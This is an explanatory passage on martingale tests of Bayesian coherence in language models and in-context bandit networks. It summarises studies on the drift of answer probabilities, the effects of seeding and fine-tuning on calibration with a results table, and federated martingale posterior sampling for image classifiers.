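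Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In their first example, with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. They suspect that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty, and that this takes a few answers to have an effect.

Two methods, seeding and fine-tuning, reduced the drift. Seeding started the list with a few answers that the model had given independently when asked the question in the normal way. Fine-tuning trained the model's probabilities at early steps to match its average probabilities at later ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drift more than seeding, and the two together worked best.

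Less drift did not always mean better uncertainty estimates. The table gives results for Llama. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the answer options.

| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Brier score, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, ARC | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
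|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78% | 0.345 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Repeated, no seeds | 50% | 0.643 | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Repeated, five seeds | 78% | 0.432 | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.330 | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Repeating the question without seeds made the answers much less accurate, and adding seeds only restored the accuracy of asking once. On CommonsenseQA, seeds reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. The fine-tuned model was better calibrated than the original on all three question sets, but its Brier score on CommonsenseQA improved only from 0.345 to 0.330. Kim and colleagues accept that a coherent model need not be well calibrated, and warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as readily as true ones.

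### What a martingale test can establish

Exchangeable forecasts are always a martingale, so a network whose forecasts really drift can't be doing exchangeable Bayesian inference. It may still predict and decide well. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, trained small networks on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The standard Bayesian method, Thompson sampling, draws θ from the posterior and picks the option that would be best for that θ. In theory, networks trained to predict the best option should behave the same way, given enough capacity and unlimited training data.

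Chen and colleagues had two kinds of network simulate their own future choices and rewards 5,000 times from the same record. The first kind failed the martingale test in every setting, and the second failed in all but two. Redesigning the first kind to ignore the order of the record did not remove the drift in its predictions. The second kind still earned almost the same rewards as Thompson sampling in one of the three tasks.

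With 5,000 simulations, the test can detect an average drift of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so a failure alone does not show that the drift is large. But the reported p-values were often below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which requires a drift of more than half a standard deviation.

The test compares a model's forecasts only with its own later forecasts, not with real outcomes, so a model can pass even if its forecasts are wrong. A network that never updates passes perfectly, and so does a language model that picks its first answer at random and then repeats it for ever.

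*Federated Martingale Posterior Sampling* (Zhang, Zecchin and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on real outcomes. It used a learned network that is exchangeable by design to simulate extra data, then fitted image classifiers to the real and simulated data together. On the CIFAR-10 images, averaging these classifiers gave a calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.059 for a Bayesian neural network with an explicit prior and 0.073 for a single ordinary network. When separate sites sent only compressed summaries of their data, the error rose to 0.057, still the lowest among the methods that need just one round of communication. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The results support the method's probabilities for image labels but don't test intervals for a parameter.
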